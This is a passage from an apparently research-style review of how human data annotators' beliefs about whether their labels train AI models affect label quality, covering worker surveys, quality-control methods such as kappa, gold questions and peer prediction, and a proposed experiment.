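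Developers have commercial reasons to hide their identity from workers. One Mercor worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about training a model to make hiring decisions as a recruiter would. A competitor who learned which developer had ordered that project would know what the developer was trying to build. Contracts often forbid workers to discuss what they see, but withholding the client's name is safer than relying on thousands of temporary workers to keep it secret.

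Client confidentiality is a weaker reason for hiding how the labels will be used. Mercor could tell Katya whether her criteria will train a chatbot or only test one, without saying whose chatbot it is.

People who design tasks also worry that an explanation will change the answers. One designer in Qian and colleagues' study had asked workers to annotate bias for a tool meant to prevent it in job postings. This designer thought workers should know the general subject but not details that could shape their responses. Another, when collecting people's concerns about a sensitive topic, preferred to describe the task as giving opinions about a computer system. Two others feared that long warnings and screening would leave them with too few workers.

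These designers were discussing the risk of upsetting people, but the same worry applies to using labels for training. The bargaining experiments give it some support, since people who knew they were training an AI rejected more low offers.

Telling workers too little may also harm the data. One designer noticed more short, vague answers after failing to warn workers properly about a task's content, and thought the workers might have been paying less attention. Another believed that a clear explanation made people interested in the task, so they were less likely to guess. Both are impressions from the designers' own projects, and neither shows what the same workers would have done with a different explanation.

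Sometimes annotators are uninformed even though nobody decided to withhold information from them. In Wang and colleagues' study, the people who ordered data knew little about who labelled it, how those annotators had trained or how they worked. GlobalLogic employs some of Google's raters through at least seven other firms, so a rater's question may have to pass through several companies. One designer in Qian and colleagues' study worked for an organisation with guidelines on informing workers, but said there would be no consequences for ignoring them.

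### Pride in teaching the model

Most of the Indian annotators felt positive about their work, and several were proud of what they contributed to AI. They reasoned that machine learning can't function without data, and therefore needs people like them. One said the work had to be free of errors, because wrong labels would make the machine predict wrongly and leave the carmaker with a defect.

These are beliefs about the annotators' work as a whole. People who say they are proud of their job haven't necessarily said whether they think one badly drawn box around a pedestrian would matter.

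Some US workers also felt responsible for what a model learned. A former victims' advocate regularly volunteered for tasks with disturbing content, explaining that "someone has to train the bot". Others were frustrated that the rating forms had no space for the detailed feedback they thought would improve the tool.

Annotators have quotas to meet, however much they care about the model. One Indian annotator's daily target rose from 30 images to 40, then 50, then 65. Companies often set the same target for drawing boxes around objects as for labelling every pixel in an image, which takes much longer. Several annotators said they preferred tasks they could finish quickly, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the targets rather than to laziness.

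In the US, more than 60% of workers said they at least occasionally skipped a task or passed it on because the estimated time was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week. A Telus worker described having five paid minutes to check whether a video broke the rules, even if the video lasted three hours. A reviewer with that time limit could approve a video she has barely watched, even if she is certain that her label will train a model.

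Andrew Lauzon, a rater at GlobalLogic, said that when raters didn't know something, their instructions were to ask Google's Gemini model instead of spending an hour on their own research. Lauzon was working on Google's AI models at the time, so some of his labels might have reflected Gemini's answers more than his own judgment. A rater who followed this instruction could believe he was teaching the model while repeating its mistakes in his labels.

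The Indian companies did measure their annotators' work. For every four or five annotators, one checker reviewed every detail of every file. A senior checker then sampled the results, and a project manager checked them again. Accuracy was usually around 98% when the data reached the client, but that was after other people had corrected the annotators' work. Wang and colleagues did not compare the error rates of annotators who were proud of the work with those of annotators who had become disillusioned.

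Even if the researchers had found that proud annotators made fewer mistakes, they couldn't have told from that whether pride made people careful or people were proud because the checkers rarely found anything wrong. An annotator can't settle this in an interview, because she doesn't know how she would have labelled the same images if she had expected nobody to use the labels. The researchers also worked for Google, which may have given annotators a reason to sound conscientious.

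Only one of the 12 people who relied on labelled data worked for a company that told annotators how much their labels had improved its model. These updates gave annotators evidence of their influence, at least collectively. It would be interesting to know whether their accuracy changed afterwards.

### Training a replacement

In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey, 52% of respondents believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own.

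Some workers had specific reasons to think AI might replace them. One who trains Google's models had rated tasks that were themselves about rating AI. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer who works on Google projects for Accenture, said her colleagues had felt safe because an AI tool couldn't check all 400 of their style guidelines. Then the number of guidelines began to shrink towards 200. She suspected the company would rather accept worse writing than keep paying writers. Others disagreed, including a senior rater who thought AI could never truly replace her skills.

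A worker who says she is training her replacement is saying both that her work teaches the model and that employers will use the model to cut jobs. She may be much more confident of the second belief. She could also expect to lose her job whether or not she takes part.

Peter Valdes-Dapena, a motoring journalist who lost his job in 2024, seems to think this way. He critiques AI-written news articles for Mercor. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by Futurism, he said, "I didn't invent AI and I'm not going to uninvent it," and added that the technology would carry on if he stopped. He is almost certainly right about his own influence. His reasoning resembles the excuse that Klockmann and colleagues think people make when many others share responsibility for an algorithm. But he was explaining why he took the work, which doesn't mean he does it carelessly.

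Other journalists found the work reassuring. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* is based on 2026 interviews with four freelancers in Canada, India, Germany and the US. Two wondered whether they were training their replacements, but none rejected AI outright, and they generally thought it couldn't reproduce a journalist's judgement and creativity. Nieman Lab had earlier spoken to journalists who worked for the platform Outlier to supplement or replace their income. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Meet the Journalists Training AI Models for Meta and OpenAI*, one of them, McCanna, saw the work as a way to learn about AI tools, and it had convinced her that models still depended on people.

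People may therefore fear a model less when they see its mistakes every day, and more when their task copies their own job. Both reactions could change quickly as models improve, so people interviewed in early 2025 may feel differently now.

News reports sometimes state as fact the fear that annotators are training AI to replace them. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026), a New York Times article by Lora Kelley, opens by saying that Mercor pays its contractors more than $4 million a day to help make their own jobs obsolete. This is the newspaper's description, and it doesn't show how many of the contractors would agree.

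People who refuse this work are largely missing from the evidence, since researchers and reporters look for people who do it. Many probably accept work they have doubts about because they need the money. Katya found it depressing that a company wanted her to teach a model the job she had lost, but she was short of money and needed somewhere to live. In the US survey, 86% of workers worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. One Outlier worker assumed the results would be used for warfare and policing, which the worker did not support. According to bianet, the better-paid part of this workforce includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates who can't find other jobs.

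The survey and interviews don't show whether fear of replacement makes raters less careful, or whether needing next month's pay keeps them careful despite it. To find out, a researcher would have to ask raters about this fear and compare their accuracy on the same items, preferably without their employer seeing what they say about it.

### Checked but not heard

Annotators in these studies more often described close monitoring by people who explained very little than suggested that nobody looked at their work. Each morning, the Indian annotators received a list of errors to correct before starting new work. Mercor required Katya to install monitoring software. In the US survey, 31% of workers said they had been suspended, and only 14% thought their employer had made the standards for keeping their job completely clear.

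Many annotators thought that nobody would listen to them. Of the 25 annotators in India, only one described a client adopting his suggestion, to add a magnifying-glass icon to the labelling software. One former Outlier worker, an expert in business, recalled a reviewer without that expertise marking down a response. Managers discouraged appeals and advised people to raise their average by completing more tasks.

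Task designers sometimes confirm this impression. One designer in Qian and colleagues' study had stopped asking for feedback, believing that workers would exaggerate their difficulties simply because the form gave them the chance. Another thought feedback on a task for one product would be useless for later ones.

Annotators who expect their work to be checked, but don't expect anyone to be interested in their reasoning, may concentrate on passing the check. Rothschild and colleagues describe several requesters' checks. One requester used software to detect pasted text. Another recorded workers' keystrokes and became suspicious of anyone who always chose option B. A third rejected work finished much faster than the team expected, although someone who draws boxes around objects all day may well be faster than the person who designed the task.

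Some requesters treat the most common answer as correct and reject the others. Rejections can limit a worker's future work, because requesters often admit only people with high approval ratings. Three requesters set minimums of 95%, 98% and 99%. To stay at 99%, a worker can have at most ten rejections in 1,000 tasks, or one in 100.

Suppose the refund reviewer did this kind of work and thought the chatbot's polite refusal to the customer who had been in hospital deserved a 2. If she expected most people to give it a 4, and the requester rejected unusual answers, a 4 would be safer. She might read the reply carefully and still give a rating she didn't believe, because she was predicting other people's labels. If many reviewers did the same, their agreement would look like evidence of quality.

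Rothschild and colleagues interviewed requesters, not workers, so their interviews show that this incentive exists but not how often people act on it. The requesters judged quality by agreement, speed and click patterns. They would probably have missed the reviewer who changed her 2 to a 4, and might have rejected her if she had been honest.

Few annotators say that nobody uses their work. This doesn't mean that everyone's work is used, because annotators usually can't see when a developer filters out their labels or stores them unused. But the rarity of such statements does suggest that the warning in Chandler and Kapelner's experiment created a belief that is unusual in ordinary annotation jobs.

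### Is bad feedback deliberate?

Requesters often suspect bad intentions. Several of those in Rothschild and colleagues' study talked about "bad actors", and one said he rejected work only when somebody was deliberately trying to poison the data. They praised good data, but none of them described an individual worker as good. A requester who receives a wrong label can't see why it is wrong. The worker may have misread the instructions, run out of time, disagreed with the majority or clicked at random to get paid, all without meaning to sabotage the model.

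Using AI to do the work is similarly ambiguous. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that several contractors had lost their jobs for this. They may have wanted to save time or thought the AI would give a better answer, and the dismissals alone don't show what they believed about their influence on OpenAI's models. Lauzon's account makes the motive even harder to infer, because his managers at a different company had told raters to ask an AI.

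The AI company Writer's 2026 survey of workers who undermine their employers' AI is also poor evidence of deliberately false labels. It covers much more than labelling, so someone could count as undermining AI without having rated or corrected a model's output. Writer also sells AI to businesses, so it has a commercial interest in how they understand resistance to it.

The workers quoted by AWU-CWA and TechEquity describe rushing, skipping tasks and relying on Gemini, but none describes giving false labels to harm a model. They would have had little reason to admit it, though, even anonymously. Most of the workers in Dzieza's article asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation just for talking to a reporter, and confessing to sabotage would have put them at much greater risk.

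## Whether quality checks catch the effect, and what reduces it

Developers usually look for bad labels by comparing annotators' labels with one another or with trusted answers. Comparing annotators works well against carelessness but can miss a mistake they all make. Annotators' beliefs about training could easily cause such a mistake, since everyone on a project reads the same advertisement and instructions.

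### Agreement and majority vote

Two reviewers who approve nearly everything will often agree, even if neither of them reads the replies. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

pₒ is the share of items on which they agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each labelled at random at her usual rate. Suppose each reviewer approves 90% of refund replies, and they agree on 90% of them. Chance alone would produce agreement on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so κ is only 0.08/0.18, or 0.44.

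A low kappa can reflect a hard question. Two trained annotators marked 50 articles for *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark on cognitive biases in news, and their kappa ranged from 0.23 for one type of bias to 0.63 for another. The paper attributes some of this to good-faith disagreement.

A high kappa can be more misleading. Suppose five reviewers answer yes-or-no questions about replies, and each gets 20% of them wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least three of them slip on the same item:

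10(0.2)³(0.8)² + 5(0.2)⁴(0.8) + (0.2)⁵ = 0.058

If all five annotators instead misjudge the same 20% of items, voting corrects none of those errors. The table assumes that "yes" is the right answer half the time.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer's error rate | 20% | 20% |
| How often two reviewers agree | 68% | 100% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.36 | 1 |
| Errors after five vote | 5.8% | 20% |
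| Errors after eleven vote | 1.2% | 20% |

A developer who used kappa to choose between these two sets of labels would pick the one with more than three times as many errors after the vote.

*Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on AI in education, warns that a team can agree perfectly while sharing a bias. This can happen when annotators share a reading of the guidelines that the writer did not intend, according to *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (2022). Recruiting a more varied group may expose such a misreading, but it would help less with a belief that the project itself creates, for instance by telling all annotators that their ratings will make the chatbot stricter.

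### Estimating who is reliable

A developer can estimate each annotator's accuracy and weight their votes accordingly, instead of counting every vote equally. Dawid and Skene introduced the standard method in 1979 to infer patients' true responses from recorded answers, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019). A common version starts by treating the majority answers as true and counting how often each annotator departs from them, separately for each kind of answer. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to annotators who seem accurate, and repeats both steps until the results settle. If errors are equally likely in both directions, an annotator who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. She can outvote five colleagues who are right 60% of the time, whose weights add up to 2.0.

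The method's key assumption, according to *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), is that annotators' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. Suppose four reviewers share a misunderstanding that leads them to the same wrong answer on 20% of items, and a fifth is always right. Starting from the majority's answers, the method would rate the four as perfect and the fifth as 80% accurate, then give her less weight. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) reports a related problem with real safety ratings, where the method treated legitimate minority opinions as incompetence.

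Another check compares an annotator only with herself. Liu and colleagues propose showing some items twice and counting how often the two labels match. In their model, the chance of a match is:

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

η is the share of items she labels carefully, and δ allows for honest changes of mind. With δ at 0.1, someone who is always careful matches herself 95% of the time, while someone who is careful on 80% of items does so 86% of the time.

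This suits questions of taste, where an expert's disagreement with an annotator is weak evidence of carelessness. Liu and colleagues calculate that, on three of the four datasets they examined, an expert would need to inspect roughly 100 to 500 comparisons per annotator to judge reliably how careful she is. If she produces 1,000 a week, that is 10% to 50% of her weekly output, and paying the expert to do the labelling might make as much sense.

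Checking whether annotators give the same item the same label twice can expose some biased labels, because the inconsistent annotators studied by Ghafouri and colleagues tended to lean in particular directions. But this check will probably miss a reviewer who marks down every firm reply because she fears the chatbot will become harsher, since she would do the same both times.

### Ten changed votes

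Suppose 100 careful reviewers would prefer the 30-day reply to the 60-day reply by 70 to 30. Ten of the 70 then vote for the 60-day reply instead, because they think more votes for firm replies will teach the chatbot to turn customers away. The vote becomes 60 to 40, and the score gap falls from 0.85 to 0.41.

These are the same figures as in the earlier example, where half of the reviewers chose at random, so the developer can't tell from the vote whether reviewers were careless or strategic. Showing the pair again would help, because careless reviewers would repeat their choice only about half the time, while the ten who switched would probably make the same choice again.

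*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) concerns biases that arise from raters' condition while they work. It notes that neural networks often tolerate a lot of random label noise, but that ordinary training does not remove errors in a consistent direction.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) looked for the sources of reward models' biases in their training data, and its results suggest that standard RLHF magnifies subtle patterns in that data. Its remedy is to add pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature is explicitly marked as worse. A developer can do this for a bias it has already noticed, such as favouring long answers, but it would first have to detect any shift caused by annotators' beliefs.

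### Gold questions tied to pay

Gold questions can reveal a shared mistake if whoever wrote the answers doesn't share it. If reviewers all misjudge 20% of items and the gold questions are typical, each reviewer will fail about four out of 20 gold questions.

Gold questions are rarely typical of the work being checked. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* recommends choosing items that look like the rest of the work but have very clear answers, since a wrong answer to a close call is weak evidence of low effort. The 60-day refund would make a good gold question by this standard. A reviewer's beliefs about training have most room to affect her rating of the polite refusal to the customer who had been in hospital, which would not make a good gold question because the right rating is less clear.

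The researchers tested their approach on 90 people from Prolific, who chose the safer answer in each of nine pairs. Two of the pairs were gold questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. The gold questions looked like all the others for 45 people and contained an instruction such as "select Response 1" for the rest.

| Type of gold question | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, among people who passed | Among people who failed |
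|---|---|---|
| Looked like ordinary items | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contained an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated careful annotators from careless ones somewhat better, though with so few people the difference could be chance. The paper suggests that these questions also influenced behaviour more, but that doesn't follow, because the researchers classed people as careful or careless by how they answered. Everyone could earn the bonus, so the experiment can't show whether it made anyone more careful.

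The theory in the same paper explains why adding gold questions has diminishing returns. Suppose the pass mark is 80% and the company checks 1,000 answers. An annotator who is right 95% of the time is almost certain to pass, so she can reduce her effort until she is only just above the mark. Liu and colleagues find that paying in proportion to measured quality works better than an all-or-nothing bonus as checks increase. They measure how far the company's results fall short of what it could achieve if it could observe quality perfectly. Quadrupling the checks cuts this shortfall to about a quarter with proportional pay, but only to a little under half with the bonus.

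These results assume an annotator who cares only about pay and effort. Experiments with real bonuses, including the one on emissions tables in *Bias in the Loop*, have found small effects. Pay also depends on what the company checks, so it could make reviewers more careful about time limits without changing their views on the hospital case.

### Paying people to agree

Peer prediction is a way to reward good answers when nobody knows the right ones. It pays an annotator according to how well her answers match or predict her colleagues'. The weakness of the simplest version is that everyone can earn the maximum by always clicking "approve".

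In a later version, called correlated agreement, an annotator gains a point if her answer on a reply matches a colleague's answer on the same reply, and loses a point if it matches the colleague's answer on a different reply. Two annotators who approve everything match both times, so they score zero.

But the method can still reward people for sharing a mistake. The reviewers with independent errors agree on the same reply 68% of the time and on different replies 50% of the time, so they average 0.18 points (0.68 − 0.50). Suppose the other group's shared mistakes all turn a "yes" into a "no". Those reviewers always agree on the same reply and match on different replies 58% of the time, so they average 0.42 points (1.00 − 0.58). They score more than twice as much as the first group, although their labels are worse after the vote.

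*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) addresses one kind of shared error, in which workers copy their answers from a language model. The company also labels the items with a language model. Among items that the model gave the same answer, it compares how often workers agree on the same item with how often they agree on different items. Workers who only copy that model agree equally often in both cases, so they score about zero. In tests with two datasets of subjective labels and simulated cheats, this was the most robust of the methods compared. A company could use the same approach to remove a shift caused by beliefs about training only if it had a sample of how those beliefs change labels.

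People may also learn to exploit the payments. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, describes an experiment in which Gao and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers play a simple peer prediction game repeatedly. The workers soon coordinated on false reports that paid better, while a group on fixed pay was more truthful. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) notes that telling the truth took little effort in that game and that nobody encouraged the workers to be honest. Peer prediction might do better where good answers take work, but on the evidence so far, a developer has little reason to prefer it to a flat rate and some gold questions.

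### Stating the labelling standard

Improving the task instructions is a simpler remedy and has the best experimental support. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) randomly assigned 307 people on Prolific to one of three sets of instructions for deciding whether 100 building entrances were barrier-free for wheelchair users.

| Instructions | Accuracy |
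|---|---|
| Clear rules: no steps, a doorstep of at most 2 cm, and a handrail on any ramp | 85.6% |
| Incomplete rules: no steps, small doorsteps allowed if technically necessary, and ramps that are safe and easy to use | 76.8% |
| A general standard: wheelchair users can get in without help | 74.9% |

Half of the participants could earn a £3 bonus on top of their £4.50 pay if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct. Those offered the bonus were 80.1% accurate, compared with 78.2% for the others, and took 27% longer per image. Clear rules were therefore more effective than the bonus and required less working time from annotators, although writing the rules also takes work.

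The comparison favours the rules, because one of the researchers used the same rules to decide which answers were correct. A person given the general standard might have judged a gentle ramp without a handrail to be usable, and the researchers would have marked her wrong. Some of the ten-point gain must come from telling people which definition the answer key used.

That is still useful to a developer who has a definition in mind. If the shop wants reviewers to apply its policy, or to predict what customers would think, it can tell them so, and they will have less need to guess what their ratings are for. Laux and colleagues didn't vary what people believed about training, so it remains to be tested whether clear rules shrink the effect of those beliefs. Incomplete rules helped only a little, which suggests that a developer would have to be quite specific.

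### Feedback and experience

A developer could also show annotators what their labels changed. Studies of AI users suggest that this affects what people believe, though not always as intended. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), people who corrected an image detector were more likely to think it had used their corrections if they saw its accuracy rise. Giving feedback still lowered their trust in the system, regardless of how its accuracy changed. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) compared groups whose feedback the system used in different ways, and detected no effect on trust, estimated accuracy or how much people thought the system had changed. These results concern people's opinions of a system rather than the quality of their corrections, but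 they suggest that people may judge their influence by whatever trend they are shown, even if something else caused it.

The closest evidence on paid annotators comes from *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025). Over about a year, two groups of annotators wrote and corrected conversations with a chatbot that looks up documents, mainly to test such systems. One group had seven annotators who worked for IBM, like the researchers, and could message or call them directly. The other had 40 who worked for an outside company and communicated with the researchers only through its representative. Of these, 24 answered a survey about the work.

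In a pilot, the two groups produced similar conversations. After the researchers told both groups that the questions were too easy, the internal group improved much more.

| | Internal | External |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per conversation | 7.6 | 4.2 |
| Answers edited per conversation | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Different relevant passages per conversation | 17.1 | 7.3 |
| Conversations accepted on review | 87% | 69% |

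Much of the gap in edits and passages between the internal and external groups comes from longer conversations. The internal group edited 0.92 answers per question, and the external group edited 0.71.

Annotators were not randomly assigned to the groups. The internal annotators were mostly more experienced and earned an hourly wage, while the others were paid only for accepted conversations and so had a reason to hurry. The internal annotators also reviewed the work, including their own group's. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge these problems and say their study was not controlled. Direct contact probably helped people understand a difficult task, but the feedback was about how to write better conversations and had little to do with what a model would learn from them. The study therefore can't show that a stronger sense of influence improved the work.

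Annotators also change by doing the job. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people labelled AI-written dialogues for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 174 others, then the first 30 again. By the end they were faster and more confident, and rated themselves as more competent.

On average, annotators kept only 65% of their original technique labels the second time. Agreement between annotators barely changed, from 0.319 to 0.327 on a measure similar to kappa, so a developer who checked only agreement would have missed the change in labels.

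The later labels seem to have been slightly better for training. A language model given 30 examples with the later labels scored 0.536 for overlap with the annotators' labels on other dialogues, compared with 0.521 for the earlier ones. But the same annotators labeled those other dialogues after a session that clarified the task, so the model may have been matching their new habits rather than labeling more accurately. The study also had no comparison group. For research on perceived influence, it is mainly a warning against telling annotators about training halfway through a project and attributing any later changes to what they were told.

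### How much to tell annotators

Annotators have good reasons to want to know how a developer will use their work. Some would refuse to train a weapon or a replacement for their colleagues. Others would use the information to settle ambiguities, as the Indian annotator tried to do with the roadside grass. If the developer doesn't tell them, they have to guess, and different guesses may produce different labels.

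Full disclosure also has drawbacks. Annotators who know that a company averages ratings and discards close calls know how to gain influence by exaggerating. They also have less reason to rate honestly, unless the company uses a strategyproof training method and tells them so. If a company tells annotators that it throws away a third of their labels, they may become discouraged and take less care over all of them.

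It would therefore be reasonable to tell annotators the purpose of the work and whose standard to apply, while keeping the gold questions and filtering rules private. This would still have a drawback if people who know they are training an AI become stricter, as they did in the bargaining experiments. Stating the standard might limit that change, but no experiment has combined a stated standard with telling people they are training an AI.

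A company might be tempted to tell all annotators that their labels will shape the model, whether or not this is true. Research on surveys suggests that such assurances can work. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* describes studies in which researchers told people they would earn most by answering honestly, without explaining how the payments worked. In one experiment, people said they would donate 77% of their earnings when the question was hypothetical, but gave 44% when the money was real. A group that received the assurance before answering the hypothetical question said 47%.

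The review calls this the intimidation method and objects that the claim may be untrue, since honesty pays best only under conditions nobody can guarantee. If researchers overuse the method, people may stop believing their instructions. The objection is stronger for annotation, where a false claim of influence could persuade someone to give unpaid care to labels the company plans to delete. Chandler and Kapelner misled people about tumour cells for one short task, but an employer would have to keep up the story for months with workers who can talk to one another.

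### An experiment that would settle more

Researchers could test the effect of these beliefs without deceiving anyone by randomising how the labels are actually used, along with what annotators are told about their use. Suppose the headphone shop agrees to take part. The researchers tell one group of paid annotators that their labels will help train the chatbot that customers use. They tell a second group that their labels will be used only for research and will never reach that chatbot. They tell a third group nothing about use. The shop then uses the first two groups' labels as promised.

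All three groups would have the same replies, pay, written standard and gold questions. Keeping the gold questions the same matters because Chandler and Kapelner's warning about discarded labels also suggested that nobody would check the work. At the end, the researchers would ask participants what they thought would happen to their labels, since some will have ignored or disbelieved the statement.

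Half of the replies should have an answer in the shop's policy, and half should be open questions like the hospital refund. The first half would measure accuracy, the time people take and how often they open the policy page. The second half would show whether one group leans towards leniency or strictness. Checks within a group can't detect a shift that everyone in it shares, but comparing groups that had labelled the same replies would show it.

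The experiment would need about 345 people, split into three groups of 115, which is not many more than Laux and colleagues recruited. That would give it an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the 3.7-point drop among workers who expected their labels to be discarded, if annotators' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

To measure the effect on a trained model, the researchers could divide each group into ten batches of annotators and train a small research reward model on each batch, using equal numbers of labels. Training ten models per group would show how much the results vary by chance. The promise to the second group would still hold, because its labels would train only research models.

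The reward models could then score replies that no annotator had seen. If the models gave similar scores even though the groups' labels differed, beliefs about influence would matter less to developers than the difference in labels suggests. If the models differed more than the labels did, even small changes in those beliefs would be worth controlling.
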